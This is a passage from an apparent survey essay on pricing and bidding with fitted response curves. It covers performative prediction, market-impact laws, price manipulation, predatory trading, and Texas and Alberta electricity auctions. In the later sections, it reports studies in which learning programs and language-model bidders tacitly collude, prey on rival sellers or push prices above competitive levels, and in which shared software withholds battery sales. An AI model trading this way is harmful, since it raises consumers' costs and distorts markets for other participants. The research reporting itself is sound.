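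Both programs use only a record of acceptances and refusals. Their designers reasoned about the buyer's motives, so a system can get some protection from strategic customers without modelling them itself. This protection depends on the designers having judged the customers' patience correctly. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which an auctioneer may exploit bidders who use no-regret programs, and tries to design programs that resist exploitation.

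### Refitting a rule that changes its own data

Sellers, banks and governments often respond to change by refitting their models to the latest data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses cases where the model helps cause the change. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is likely to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues call a rule stable if it best fits the data that appear while it is in use, so refitting doesn't change it. They call it optimal if it does best once its own effect on the data is taken into account. A stable rule can be far from optimal. Suppose that every year the steel planner treats last year's price as fixed and orders steel until another tonne is worth no more than that price. Its only stable order is then the 15 million tonnes it bought when it ignored its own effect on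 the price. At that order, the price is exactly what the planner expects, but the optimal order is still 10 million tonnes.

With these numbers, refitting never reaches the stable order. After buying 10 million tonnes at $800, the planner expects $800 again and orders 20 million, which pushes the price to $1,000. The next year it expects $1,000 and orders 10 million, which returns the price to $800. Its net benefit alternates between $3 billion and zero for as long as it keeps refitting. If each million tonnes raised the price by $15 instead of $20, the orders would settle at about 17 million tonnes.

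Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges on a single stable rule if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how far the data move when the rule changes, γ measures how steeply the losses curve upwards around the best rule, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the rule or the data change. For the planner, the condition is met if another million tonnes raises the price by less than it lowers the value of the next tonne. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, confirms that the guarantee disappears if any of its assumptions fails.

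Convergence to a stable rule is also no evidence that the rule is good. Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal rules are close together when the data react weakly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) showed that with a somewhat stronger reaction, when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, refitting can reliably converge on the worst rule available.

Another worry is that the optimal rule can favor exaggerated forecasts. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads shifts towards the forecast. Suppose it would land heads 70 percent of the time if the forecast were 50 percent, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds 0.2 points to that chance. The stable forecast is 75 percent, and the coin then lands heads 75 percent of the time. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 83 percent, although the coin then lands heads only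 77 percent of the time. Its error is smaller because the higher forecast makes the coin more predictable. If people reacted in the same way, a program rewarded for accuracy could learn to push them towards its forecasts without any model of their minds.

More recent work has made stability easier to achieve. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo, who showed that picking at random among the rules a no-regret algorithm has used, instead of seeking a single stable rule, is approximately stable however the data respond. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025) develops a way to measure the uncertainty in estimates while refitting continues.

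Neither advance helps the seller who charges 10 cents for advertising space worth $1, because that price is already stable. The original theory also assumes that a rule produces the same data every time it is used. This assumption fails once shoppers learn to expect a January sale, because the same December price then attracts fewer of them than it did before.

### How rational to assume people are

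If curves miss people's reactions, replacing the curves with a model in which everyone is fully informed and perfectly rational can make decisions worse, as Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) show in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*. They study yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to lend to someone with a given credit score, where applicants can raise their scores by spending money or effort.

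If applicants were perfectly rational, each would raise their score exactly to the cutoff or leave it alone, so scores would cluster at the cutoff and leave a gap just below it. US credit scores from 2003 show neither pattern, although lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620. Scores in New York's high-school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but only because teachers were raising students' scores to reach it, and the jumps disappeared after the state reformed its grading. In a field experiment in Kenya, an app paid people if it classified them as high earners. Those who knew its formula mostly changed their behaviour in the right direction, though by widely varying amounts, while those who didn't know it often changed theirs in the wrong direction.

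The model's conclusions also depend on every applicant being perfectly strategic. Suppose 600 is the best cutoff when nobody manipulates a score, and the lender has raised it to offset manipulation. If everyone is perfectly strategic, nobody is left just below the higher cutoff, so the lender sees no reason to lower it. But if even 1 percent of applicants never manipulate their scores, some of them will score between 600 and the higher cutoff, and they are more likely than not to repay. The lender lowers the cutoff to 600 to include them, strategic applicants then aim for 600, and the lender has to raise the cutoff again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that no stable cutoff exists for any mixture of strategic and non-strategic applicants, and that refitting makes the cutoff swing back and forth.

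A lender that assumes perfect rationality also sets too high a cutoff, because it expects every applicant to spend as much on manipulation as the loan is worth to them. Within a broad class of plausible models, that assumption puts the greatest burden on creditworthy people who have to raise their scores to qualify. Jagadeesan and colleagues prefer a model in which each person responds to a slightly mistaken idea of the cutoff. Their model produces smooth data, stable cutoffs and a lower best cutoff. The lender can estimate the size of the mistakes and the cost of changing a score by studying individuals, and then calculate the best cutoff without trying any out, which it couldn't do with a fitted curve.

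Sharp cutoffs cause much of this trouble, so the results may not carry over to prices. But assuming too much foresight can also mislead a seller. In the two-period example, suppose half the buyers never think about later prices. At a first price of 0.5, half of this group buys. The forward-looking buyers expect the price to fall to 0.375, so they all wait. First-period sales are 25 percent, compared with 50 percent in the static forecast and 9 percent if everyone is assumed to look ahead. The seller earns about 0.252, slightly more than it would by committing to a single price, because it can charge more to buyers who don't look ahead.

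The Coase conjecture fits data from real markets poorly. Groseclose and Tabarrok tested it on e-books, which last forever, cost little to supply and are hard to resell. They used the prices of out-of-copyright titles to measure cost. According to Tabarrok's summary, *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), prices start well above cost, sales continue over many periods, and prices sometimes rise instead of falling steadily.

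Groseclose and Tabarrok disagree about why publishers keep book prices high. Tabarrok thinks publishers can commit to a price. Groseclose favours a model by Board and Pycia in which people who don't buy a book today borrow or buy something else and never come back, which gives the seller a reason to keep its price high. If Tabarrok is right, a discount could teach readers to wait for the next one, while in Board and Pycia's model most of the readers a discount is meant to attract have already gone.

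## Large trades priced with fitted market-impact curves

A fund that has to sell a million shares in a week has a problem like Coase's monopolist, because buyers who realise it has more to sell will lower their bids. Traders usually handle this with a market-impact curve, a response function that gives the price change for an order of a given size. Unlike the monopolist, the fund can also buy back what it has sold, so an error in the curve can make deliberately moving the price look profitable.

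### Splitting an order

*Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions* (Almgren and Chriss, 1999) works out how to spread a sale over time. Its model has two kinds of price impact. Temporary impact lowers the price of the shares sold in the current period and then disappears, as when a large sale uses up the best bids and new ones replace them. Permanent impact lowers the price for the rest of the sale. In the simplest version, both are proportional to the number of shares sold. The price also moves at random, for reasons unrelated to the sale.

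Selling slowly keeps the temporary impact small but exposes the fund to random price moves for longer. Almgren and Chriss therefore minimize E + λV. Here E is the expected cost, meaning the shortfall from what the shares were worth at the start, V is the variance of that cost, and λ measures how much the trader dislikes risk. If the fund starts with X shares and has until time T, the number it should still hold at time t is

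X × sinh(κ(T − t)) / sinh(κT),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The square of κ is roughly λ times the variance of the daily price change, divided by the coefficient of temporary impact. A large κ means selling most of the shares early, and as κ approaches zero the fund sells equal amounts each day.

In their example, the fund has five days to sell a million shares at $50. The stock trades 5 million shares a day, and its price typically moves by 95 cents a day. For every 1 percent of daily volume that the fund sells in a day, it receives 12.5 cents less per share. Every 10 percent also lowers the price permanently by 12.5 cents. With a fixed cost of 6.25 cents a share and λ at one-millionth per dollar, the formulas give these results:

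| Schedule | Thousands of shares sold each day | Expected cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first day | 1,000 | $2.56 million | none |
| Equal amounts | 200, 200, 200, 200, 200 | $0.66 million | $1.04 million |
| Almgren–Chriss | 458, 252, 142, 86, 62 | $0.91 million | $0.60 million |

The fund can set this schedule before it starts trading and has no reason to revise it, because in the model past price moves don't help predict future ones. Permanent impact hardly affects the choice of schedule, since it costs about $125,000 however the fund divides the order.

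Almgren and Chriss explain that prices fall because other people detect the selling and lower their bids, but their equations don't include these people. The coefficients in their example come from rules of thumb, and they warn that an unexpected event can change the coefficients partway through a sale. They also think that impact might rise more than proportionally for very large orders.

### The square-root law

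Measurements of whole orders point the other way. Impact rises less than proportionally, and the usual formula is

impact = Y × daily volatility × √(order size / daily volume),

where impact is the percentage change in price from the start of the order to its end, and Y is a constant not far from 1.

The stock in the example has a daily volatility of 1.9 percent, and the fund's order is a fifth of daily volume. With Y at 0.84, the sale moves the price by 0.84 × 1.9 × √0.2, or 0.71 percent, which is about 36 cents. An order four times as large would move it twice as far. Orders of 1 percent of daily volume move this price by about 8 cents, so a trader who assumed that impact grows in proportion to order size would predict a move of $1.60 for the fund's order, more than four times the formula's 36 cents. The formula has no term for how long the trader takes to complete the order, and *The "double"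 square-root law* (2025) reports that impact in Tokyo does not depend on it.

Economists and physicists have long disagreed about whether the exponent is exactly one-half everywhere or varies from stock to stock. Most earlier tests used data from particular hedge funds. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) tested this in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* using records of every order from every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between January 2012 and November 2019. They treated a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction as one large order, and estimated the exponent separately for each actively traded stock. Because the exchange changed its trading system in 2015, they counted a stock before and after the change as two different stocks, which gave 2,299 estimates in total.

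The estimated exponents averaged 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. To test whether this spread reflected real differences between stocks, Sato and Kanazawa simulated prices with an exponent of exactly one-half and estimated the exponent in the same way. The simulated estimates also averaged 0.489, and their standard deviation was nearly as large, at 0.062. Correcting for this small bias puts the Tokyo average at 0.500. Estimates for 1,293 individual traders averaged 0.493 and varied more, but again about as much as in the simulations.

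The same data count against two well-known explicit models of market makers, the dealers who stand ready to buy and sell. One model derives the impact of large orders from the risk that dealers take in holding stock, and the other from the need to set fair prices. Both predict that the exponent will vary between stocks with the distribution of order sizes or of the number of pieces per order. Sato and Kanazawa found no such relationship. A forecaster who reasoned from the dealers' assumed aims would have done worse than one who used the square root.

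The forecaster still needs a value for Y, which does not seem to be universal. It averaged 0.84 across stocks and 1.50 across traders. Sato and Kanazawa, whose evidence comes from a single exchange, do not establish what determines Y or whether it changes when an exchange changes its rules.

### A curve that rewards pumping the price

An impact curve that fits past orders well can still be dangerous when an optimizer uses it to choose trades. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, Huberman and Stanzl (2004) asked which curves would let a trader profit from its own effect on the price. They defined price manipulation as a series of purchases and sales that has a positive expected profit and leaves the trader with the same holdings it started with. They proved that if a trade's permanent impact does not depend on when the trade takes place, it must be proportional to trade size to rule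 out manipulation. Temporary impact can take other shapes.

The proof compares small trades with large ones. If permanent impact rises faster than trade size, a trader can buy in large lots, which pushes the price up a lot, and sell in small ones, which pushes it down less. If impact rises more slowly than size, the trader does the reverse.

Suppose that each trade permanently moves the price, in dollars, by the square root of its size, and that the price starts at $500. Buying 100 units one at a time raises the price by $1 with each purchase, so the units cost $501, $502 and so on up to $600, for a total of $55,050. Selling all 100 in one block lowers the price by only $10, to $590, and brings in $59,000. In this model, the trader makes $3,950. The price is still $90 above where it began, so the trader can repeat the trades. If impact were $1 per unit whatever the size of the trade, the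 block would sell at $500 and the trader would lose $5,050.

An optimizer that used only the square-root curve would find this trade without modelling anyone. Six units are enough to make it profitable, and the profit on larger trades grows roughly with the square of their size, so the optimizer would trade as much as it could. It would have mind-model safety but no market safety. In a real market it would probably lose money, since the curve gives no evidence that anyone will pay $590 for the block, but its buying could still distort the price for everyone else.

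The square-root law describes whole orders, which traders nearly always split into pieces. This mistake is easy to make because the law looks like a rule about single trades. The 100 single purchases should be treated as one order, which raises the price by $10, not by $100. If the price climbs along the square-root curve as the order fills, the units cost $50,671. The block then sells at $500 a unit, so the round trip loses $671.

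Even when read correctly, the law covers the price only up to the last piece of the order. An optimizer that treats each day's purchases as a new order and assumes that their impact never fades will still find the pump. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, shows that the requirement that round trips not make money on average ties the shape of the impact curve to the way impact fades. Many models assume that impact fades exponentially, but Gatheral found that this meets the requirement only if impact is linear. Over a short enough round trip, exponentially fading impact hardly fades, so it acts almost like permanent impact. If 0.1 percent of the accumulated impact disappeared between trades in the example, the pump would still make about $3,600.

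A designer therefore has to choose the curve and the rate of fading together, and reject any combination that makes a round trip profitable. The designer can still keep the square-root law, because Mastromatteo, Bouchaud and colleagues (2014) built a model that reproduces it and proved that the model allows no price manipulation. The model describes the latent order book, meaning the orders people would place if the price came near enough, but not their reasons for trading.

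Curves that vary over time need a separate check. Huberman and Stanzl give an example in which the first two trades move the price by $1 per unit and the third does not move it. A trader who buys 10 units, buys 10 more and then sells all 20 makes $100. An optimizer with accurate curves for each hour of the day might therefore learn to push the price up when few people are trading and sell when the market is busier.

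These checks can miss manipulation that works through other people's trading rules. *Optimal attacks*, a working paper, shows that a market can pass Huberman and Stanzl's test and still allow profitable round trips if some participants have to trade when the price reaches certain levels. Suppose each unit traded moves the price by $1, and a fund must sell 30 units if the price falls to $490. Starting from $500, a trader borrows 10 units and sells them one at a time for a total of $4,945, which takes the price to $490. The fund's forced sale then takes it to $460, and the trader buys back the 10 units for $4,655, making $290. The paper proposes a test of how large such funds can become before the attack becomes profitable. An attacker needs to know the funds' rule and size, but nothing about the people who run them.

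### Traders who notice the order

A trader forced to sell may also attract others who did nothing to cause its trouble. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*, modelled what happens when large traders learn that one of them has to sell. In their example, two traders hold 8 shares each. The price is 116 and falls by one point for every share they sell to long-term investors. One trader gets into financial difficulty and must sell all 8 shares. A curve fitted in normal times predicts a fall to 108.

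The other trader knows about the forced sale, so it sells its own 8 shares at the same time and the price falls to 100. It then buys 10 shares, the most it can hold, while the price recovers to 110. The distressed trader receives 864 for its shares, compared with 896 if it had sold alone. The difference of 32 is the other trader's gain from selling first instead of waiting to buy. The estimate of one point per share was correct for the distressed trader's own sales, but it did not account for the other trader's sales.

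The outcome depends heavily on who the other traders are. Brunnermeier and Pedersen also consider cases in which a third of the traders are in distress and the traders' combined holdings and capacity stay the same. The price falls 3.3 points below its final level with two predators, 0.8 points with six, and 0.3 points with eighteen. The drop is smaller with more predators because each hurries to buy back before the rest. If the healthy traders have enough unused capacity, they buy from the start and the price rises while the distressed traders are still selling. To choose between these forecasts, a seller would need to know its rivals' positions and limits.

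Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish predation from manipulation because the predator profits from another trader's effect on the price rather than its own. A rule that forbids profitable round trips on an optimizer's own impact would therefore not stop the optimizer from preying on others, which would only require a signal that another trader had to sell.

Their evidence that this happens is mostly anecdotal. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was failing in 1998, other firms allegedly sold the assets they knew it would have to sell. When the bank UBS Warburg planned to hire Enron's traders without taking over their positions, opponents feared that the traders would use what they knew about Enron's holdings. Predation could seriously endanger a distressed seller and still barely show up in a fitted curve. The Tokyo estimates average over more than 200 million orders, so a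 few forced sales would hardly change them.

### Learning programs in the same market

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train programs to execute large orders, letting them try different actions and repeat those that earn more. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) points out that most of these programs train in a simulated market where impact follows fixed rules, so the market makers never adapt to the program. A program trained this way could learn to exploit a flaw in the rules, such as the square-root pump, and would get no practice against predatory traders. *ABIDES-MARL* offers a simulator in which the traders on the other side of the market are also strategic agents.

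In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2024) trained two programs together in a market with Almgren–Chriss impact. Each program had to sell 100 shares, initially worth $10 each, in ten steps. It received the time, its own remaining shares and the latest price as inputs, but not the other program's trades.

The two sellers would have the lowest combined loss if each sold 10 shares per step. By the model's equations, each would then lose about $11.00 to market impact. But if one sells evenly, the other can reduce its loss to about $9.70 by selling most of its shares in the first few steps, which raises the even seller's loss to $13.40. At the Nash equilibrium, each sells about 19 shares in the first step and 4 in the last, and loses $11.22.

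Lillo and Macrì trained 20 pairs of programs at each of three levels of random price movement. With almost no random movement, most pairs had costs between the Nash and joint-best levels, so both programs sold at better prices than at the Nash equilibrium. With more random movement, only about half the pairs did so. In most of the others, one program sold faster and had lower costs while the slower one had higher costs, much as in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model. Neither program had a model of the other. Each could detect the other's sales only through the price, and random movement made those sales harder to detect.

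Lillo and Macrì say that the cooperative results might be compatible with tacit collusion, meaning cooperation without an agreement. They also review studies that attribute similar results to programs that stop exploring too early. The gain from cooperating is only about 2 percent of the trading cost here, so the predatory results seem more worrying, at least for the program that loses.

*Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) examines whether such cooperation depends on what the programs can observe. Some programs receive current prices, feedback during the sale or the history of prices and trades, while others follow a complete schedule set before the sale begins. As its title indicates, the paper attributes the better-than-Nash prices to memory. If that is right, limiting a trading program's memory may do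 more for market safety than forbidding it to model other agents. The drawback is that a program with a fixed schedule, like a fund following Almgren and Chriss's, will keep selling as planned even when a predator is selling alongside it.

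## Power generators bidding in the Texas electricity auction

Fisher doubted that economists would ever solve the problem of a seller whose best price depends on what it expects a few large rivals to do. Electricity auctions are a good place to measure how much this matters, because the market operator records every bid and economists can estimate each plant's running costs from fuel prices and engineering data. They can then compare what a generator earned with what it would have earned in two other cases: if it had used a fitted curve, and if it had known its rivals' bids exactly.

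### How the auction works

Texas opened its wholesale electricity market in 2001. Generators sold most of their power through private contracts, and each one told the grid operator, ERCOT, a day ahead how much it planned to produce each hour. These plans never matched actual use exactly. ERCOT needed extra power if an evening was unexpectedly hot, and some plants had to cut back if it was unexpectedly cool. A balancing auction, which handled 2 to 5 percent of the state's electricity, made up the difference.

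Each generator submitted a schedule of how much it would add to or subtract from its planned output at each price. ERCOT added up the schedules and found the price at which the total matched what it needed. All the generators then traded at that price.

Retail prices did not change with the auction price, so ERCOT needed the same amount of power at any auction price. A generator's residual demand was this fixed amount minus its rivals' offers, so it sloped downward only because rivals offered more power at higher prices.

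### Why the curve is enough for a single auction

Before the auction, a generator may have promised its customers some power at a fixed price. A higher auction price gains it nothing on this contracted quantity, so it benefits only on what it supplies beyond that. Like the monopolist, it should raise its price until the gain from another dollar on these extra units equals the margin on the sales it would lose. The slope of the residual demand curve gives the number of lost sales. This is the rule derived by Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*:

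price − marginal cost = (supply − contracted quantity) / (−slope of residual demand).

A generator that supplies less than it has promised must buy the rest at the auction price, so it should bid below cost to push that price down.

Suppose a generator has a marginal cost of $25 per megawatt-hour and has contracted to supply 200 megawatts (MW). Its rivals offer 40 MW more for each extra dollar, and on a hot evening its residual demand is 1,800 − 40p, where p is the price. Its best price is $32.50, at which it supplies 500 MW. The $7.50 markup over marginal cost is the 300 MW it sells beyond its contract divided by 40. On a milder evening, when ERCOT needs 400 MW less, the best price is $27.50 and the generator supplies 300 MW. On a cool evening, when ERCOT needs 800 MW less than on the hot one, the best price is $22.50 and the generator supplies 100 MW. All three points lie on the line where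 supply equals 200 + 40(p − 25). The generator can submit that line as its schedule and get the best result every evening without forecasting the weather.

Under the rule, the rivals' costs, contracts and beliefs matter only through the bids they lead to, which add up to a single curve. Rivals bid at the same time as the generator, so they cannot change their bids after seeing its bid. If two different accounts of the rivals' thinking predict the same curve, the generator should make the same bid under either. Fisher's regress still helps determine what the rivals bid, but a generator that can forecast the curve does not have to work through the regress.

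One schedule was enough in the example because changes in demand shifted the curve sideways without changing its slope. Hortaçsu and Puller show that one schedule is enough whenever uncertainty, including uncertainty about rivals' private contracts, shifts the curve without rotating it. A generator would then keep its schedule even if it saw every rival's bid in advance. If the curve may also rotate, no single schedule is best in every case. Suppose the rivals might offer only 20 MW more per dollar. The best schedule in that case would be 200 + 20(p − 25), and the generator would have to choose one of the two schedules or compromise. If it chooses the wrong one, it loses about 11 percent of what it could gain by trading beyond its contracts.

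The condition held fairly well in Texas. A typical change in a generator's contract position altered the slope of its bids by about 4 percent of the average slope. The Lower Colorado River Authority was an exception, since changes in its contracts could explain half the variation in the slope of its bids.

### Bids from three days earlier

A generator still has to forecast the curve. Hortaçsu and Puller tested a deliberately naive method that assumes rivals will repeat their bids from three days earlier. ERCOT published the sum of all bids after two days, so a generator could subtract its own bids to get its rivals' total and calculate its best schedule against that total. Hortaçsu and Puller applied the method to one generator at a time, in weekday evening auctions between September 2001 and January 2003. They left out hours when congested power lines split the state into separate markets.

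On average, the naive method would have earned a generator $1,193 an hour more than staying out of the auction. The best schedule in hindsight, calculated from the bids rivals actually made, would have earned $1,204. The real bidders did much worse. The table shows what five of them earned or could have earned, in dollars an hour above staying out:

| Generator | Actual bids | Naive method | Best in hindsight | Share of best achieved |
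|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | 3,422 | 4,268 | 4,333 | 79% |
| City of Bryan | 221 | 488 | 488 | 45% |
| TXU | 1,243 | 3,056 | 3,159 | 39% |
| Calpine | 820 | 2,168 | 2,214 | 37% |
| Guadalupe | 140 | 2,356 | 2,380 | 6% |

Of the 35 generators in the study, 22 achieved less than 20 percent of the best result, and two of those would have done better by staying out of the auction.

Most generators bid too steeply, meaning they offered too little extra power as the price rose and cut back too little as it fell. One evening, Guadalupe had a plant that could raise or lower its output at a cost of $28. It offered no extra power until the price reached $33 and no reduction until the price fell to $11, so it usually sold nothing.

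For some small firms, better bidding may not have been worth the cost. One market participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple bidding operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run. The running cost alone is $114 an hour, while Denton, a small city utility, could have gained at most $31 an hour from perfect bidding. Cost doesn't explain why Guadalupe bid poorly, at least in the evening hour that the study covers, because it gave up more than $2,200 an hour.

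The test holds the rivals' bids fixed, so it measures what one generator could have gained if nobody reacted. Guadalupe would have sold 396 MW on average instead of 12 MW, and its rivals would have seen the difference in the published totals within two days. The generators could also hardly all have earned these profits at once, because their best individual outputs total about 5,700 MW, while the auction traded 915 MW on average.

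Better bidding by the small firms would probably have made the market more efficient. In the 62 auctions with complete cost data, producing the balancing power cost 27 percent more than it would have if every firm had bid its marginal cost. Hortaçsu and Puller attribute about a fifth of the excess to six firms that used their market power skilfully, and the rest to firms whose steep bids kept cheap plants idle.

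### Firms that expect too little from their rivals

The first study found the steep bids but had no theory of why firms made them. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) explained them with a cognitive hierarchy model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong had published in 2004. The model ranks players by how many steps ahead they think. In the 2019 paper's version, a level-0 generator supplies its contracted quantity whatever the price. A level-1 generator assumes that all its rivals are at level 0 and makes the best bid against them. A level-2 generator assumes that its rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, and so on. Every generator above level 0 applies the markup rule to the residual demand it believes it faces.

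Low-level generators bid steeply because they expect their rivals to offer little extra power when the price rises. Suppose the large rivals are all at level 0, and only small firms outside the hierarchy respond to the price, by 20 MW per dollar. A level-1 generator that wants to sell 300 MW beyond its contracts will ask for $15 above its cost. If costs are constant, it also offers 20 MW more for each extra dollar. A level-2 generator that expects one large rival to bid this way therefore expects a total response of 40 MW per dollar, and asks for only $7.50 above its cost for the same 300 MW.

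Hortaçsu and colleagues studied 12 generators in 99 auctions between August 2002 and January 2003. They used each generator's costs to calculate the bid it would have made at every level from 0 to 20. They then looked for the relationship between size and level that brought the predicted bids closest to the real ones. This would have been very difficult without cost data, because a generator may bid high either because its costs are high or because it expects little competition.

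Larger generators were at higher levels. The smallest of the 12 had about a 50 percent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 percent chance of being at level 1. Firms whose trading staff had degrees in economics, business or finance were also at higher levels.

A nuclear plant's shutdown for about two months in the autumn of 2002 provided a test by taking 2,300 MW out of the market. Costlier plants made up the shortfall, so each generator's rivals had less cheap power to offer and its residual demand probably became steeper. The three largest generators had been offering about 73 MW more for each extra dollar, but offered only about 26 MW more during the outage. Part of that fall reflected changes in their own costs. The fall was 19 MW per dollar after allowing for these changes and for lasting differences between the firms. The three smallest generators adjusted to changes in their own costs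 but did not bid more steeply in response to the outage.

Hortaçsu and colleagues also re-estimated the hierarchy without the outage period and used it to predict each generator's profits during the outage. It explained 56 percent of the variation in profits, compared with 25 percent for a model in which every generator makes the best bid against its rivals' actual bids. The comparison somewhat favoured the hierarchy, because the researchers had chosen its level-0 behaviour after seeing how the worst bidders behaved. Even so, the hierarchy predicted well in conditions that had not been used to estimate it.

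### Predicting rivals and profiting from the prediction

The hierarchy's success shows that a model of firms' reasoning can predict their behaviour after a shock, but not that a generator would earn more by having such a model. The model it beat assumes that every firm bids optimally, which the 2008 study had already shown to be false. A generator using three-day-old bids doesn't need that assumption, because it expects its rivals to keep bidding as they did then, whether or not those bids were optimal.

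The Texas data give an upper bound on what a better forecast could have earned. Even a perfect model of the rivals could only predict the bids they were about to make, so in a single auction it could not beat the best schedule in hindsight. On average, that schedule earned $11 an hour more than the naive method. Even if the gain were that large in every hour of the year, it would total about $96,000, less than a tenth of the running cost of a simple bidding operation. TXU had the most to gain, at $103 an hour, or about 3 percent of its best result.

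Small errors in the slope also had little effect on profit. In an appendix, Hortaçsu and colleagues measured the unpredictable variation in the slope caused by firms outside the hierarchy. If the largest generator had overestimated the slope by twice the standard deviation of this variation, or 14 MW per dollar, its median loss of profit would have been zero.

A model of rivals should help most just after a shock, when old bids are out of date. But after three days of the nuclear outage, the naive method would have been using bids made during the outage. The $1,193 average covers a period that includes the outage, although it could hide a large loss in the first few days.

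The outage also doesn't show how the large generators knew what to do. They may have reasoned that their rivals would have to run more expensive plants, or they may have refitted their residual demand curves to the new bids. Hortaçsu and colleagues treat the hierarchy as an "as-if" model, and suggest that high-level firms may have had staff estimating residual demand, perhaps from the published totals. If so, the firms that seem best at reasoning about others may instead have had the best estimates of residual demand.

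An explicit model is more clearly useful when a change has no precedent in the data. Hortaçsu and colleagues used theirs to simulate mergers. If a large generator took over a small one's bidding, the small firm's cheap plants would run more often and the total cost of production would fall, despite the increase in market power. If it took over a medium-sized generator's bidding, the cost would rise. They could not have estimated these effects from old bids alone, because the firms had never bid as one.

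### Curves with shelves in Alberta

The markup rule can mislead a generator when the residual demand curve is irregular. In *Analyzing Firm Behaviour in Restructured Electricity Markets* (2019), Brown and Eckert examined three large generators in Alberta, Canada, during the busiest hours of March 2013. The generators' residual demand curves often had flat shelves joined by steep drops. On a steep stretch, a generator can raise its price and lose few sales, while on a shelf, a small price increase loses many sales.

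Profit can then have two peaks, one at a high price with low sales and one at a low price with high sales. Both satisfy the markup rule, and a small change in demand can change which is more profitable. In one hour, a 25 MW increase in demand raised the most profitable price for the generator Capital Power from below $400 to above $600 and reduced the amount it should sell.

A schedule that followed the best points would sometimes offer less power at a higher price, which the auction's rules forbid. This happened in 80 percent of hours for Capital Power, 88 percent for TransCanada and 36 percent for ATCO. Brown and Eckert therefore tried a simple upward-sloping schedule that used only the higher-priced points. It would have earned 97 to 98 percent of the profit from the best points.

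So a generator facing such a curve needs to know more than the slope near the current price. If it adjusted its price in small steps, as Besbes and Zeevi's seller does, it could settle on the lower profit peak, which is why they assume in their proof that revenue has only one peak. It could find the higher peak by calculating its profit at every price along the curve. Like the Texas test, this calculation takes the rivals' offers as given, so the generator still doesn't need to know why they bid as they do.

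The generators' actual bids earned 39 percent of the best result for Capital Power, 67 percent for TransCanada and 87 percent for ATCO. These shares leave out income from contracts. If contract prices matched auction prices, the profit Capital Power missed equaled about 10 percent of its overall operating profit. The ban on downward-sloping schedules doesn't explain the missed profit, since the simple schedule obeyed it. Capital Power sold about 143 MW less than it should have. This could have been a mistake, as in Texas, but Alberta's generators faced allegations of coordinated bidding at the time. A generator that expects rivals to react in later auctions may give up profit today on purpose, so a poor score in a one-shot test doesn't always mean poor judgement.

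### Programs that learn to bid

A program can also learn a bidding schedule by trial and error. Xu, Jing and Pan (2026), in *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework*, trained programs to submit schedules with several price steps in a simulated electricity market. A single learner came within about 3.3 percent of the highest possible profit. When several learned together, they ended up close to a Nash equilibrium. To check this, Xu and colleagues froze the other generators' bids and trained a new program to respond to them as profitably as it could, and found that no generator could gain more than about 1.3 percent by switching.

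Programs that reason in words may cope better with change. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (Lotfi, Ghrayeb and Abu-Rub, 2026) compared language models with a simple learner that mostly repeats its most successful bid. After both moved to a market unlike the one they had learned in, the simple learner's results dropped sharply, while the language models kept trading successfully. This is some evidence that reasoning helps after a shock, but the simple learner is a weak baseline, and a program that refitted a residual demand curve to recent bids might also have coped. When all the traders were language models, the sellers also pushed prices above the Nash level.

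When generators learn how to bid, the assumption that rivals' bids stay fixed can fail. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) trained four simulated generators together and then forced one of them to make the best one-shot bid. In two of the three markets they examined closely, rivals responded by temporarily lowering their own bids, which reduced the deviating generator's profit. A generator that assumed its rivals' bids were fixed would have overestimated its gain. Prices were also high in the third market, probably because of bottlenecks in the power lines, but no rivals retaliated there.

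Evidence from Australia's electricity market suggests that shared bidding software can also weaken competition. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studied large batteries there. Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known. In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of other companies' batteries using the same software. This happened only where one provider ran more than about 30 percent of the battery capacity priced close to the market price. Eschenbaum estimates that it costs consumers $5.5 million a year. A program that used one residual demand curve for all the batteries it ran, and maximized their combined profit, would hold back sales in the same way without modeling how anyone else thinks. A regulator that looked only at who owned the batteries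 would still count them as independent competitors.

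## Rival sellers that each fit a demand curve and ignore the others

Hortaçsu and Puller found that a generator in Texas could have earned close to the maximum by assuming that its rivals would repeat their old bids, but they tested this on one generator at a time. If every seller in a market fits a curve to its own sales and keeps repricing, each seller's sales also reflect the others' price changes. Some researchers had suggested that this needs no separate treatment, because a curve fitted to data from a competitive market should already include the effects of competition.

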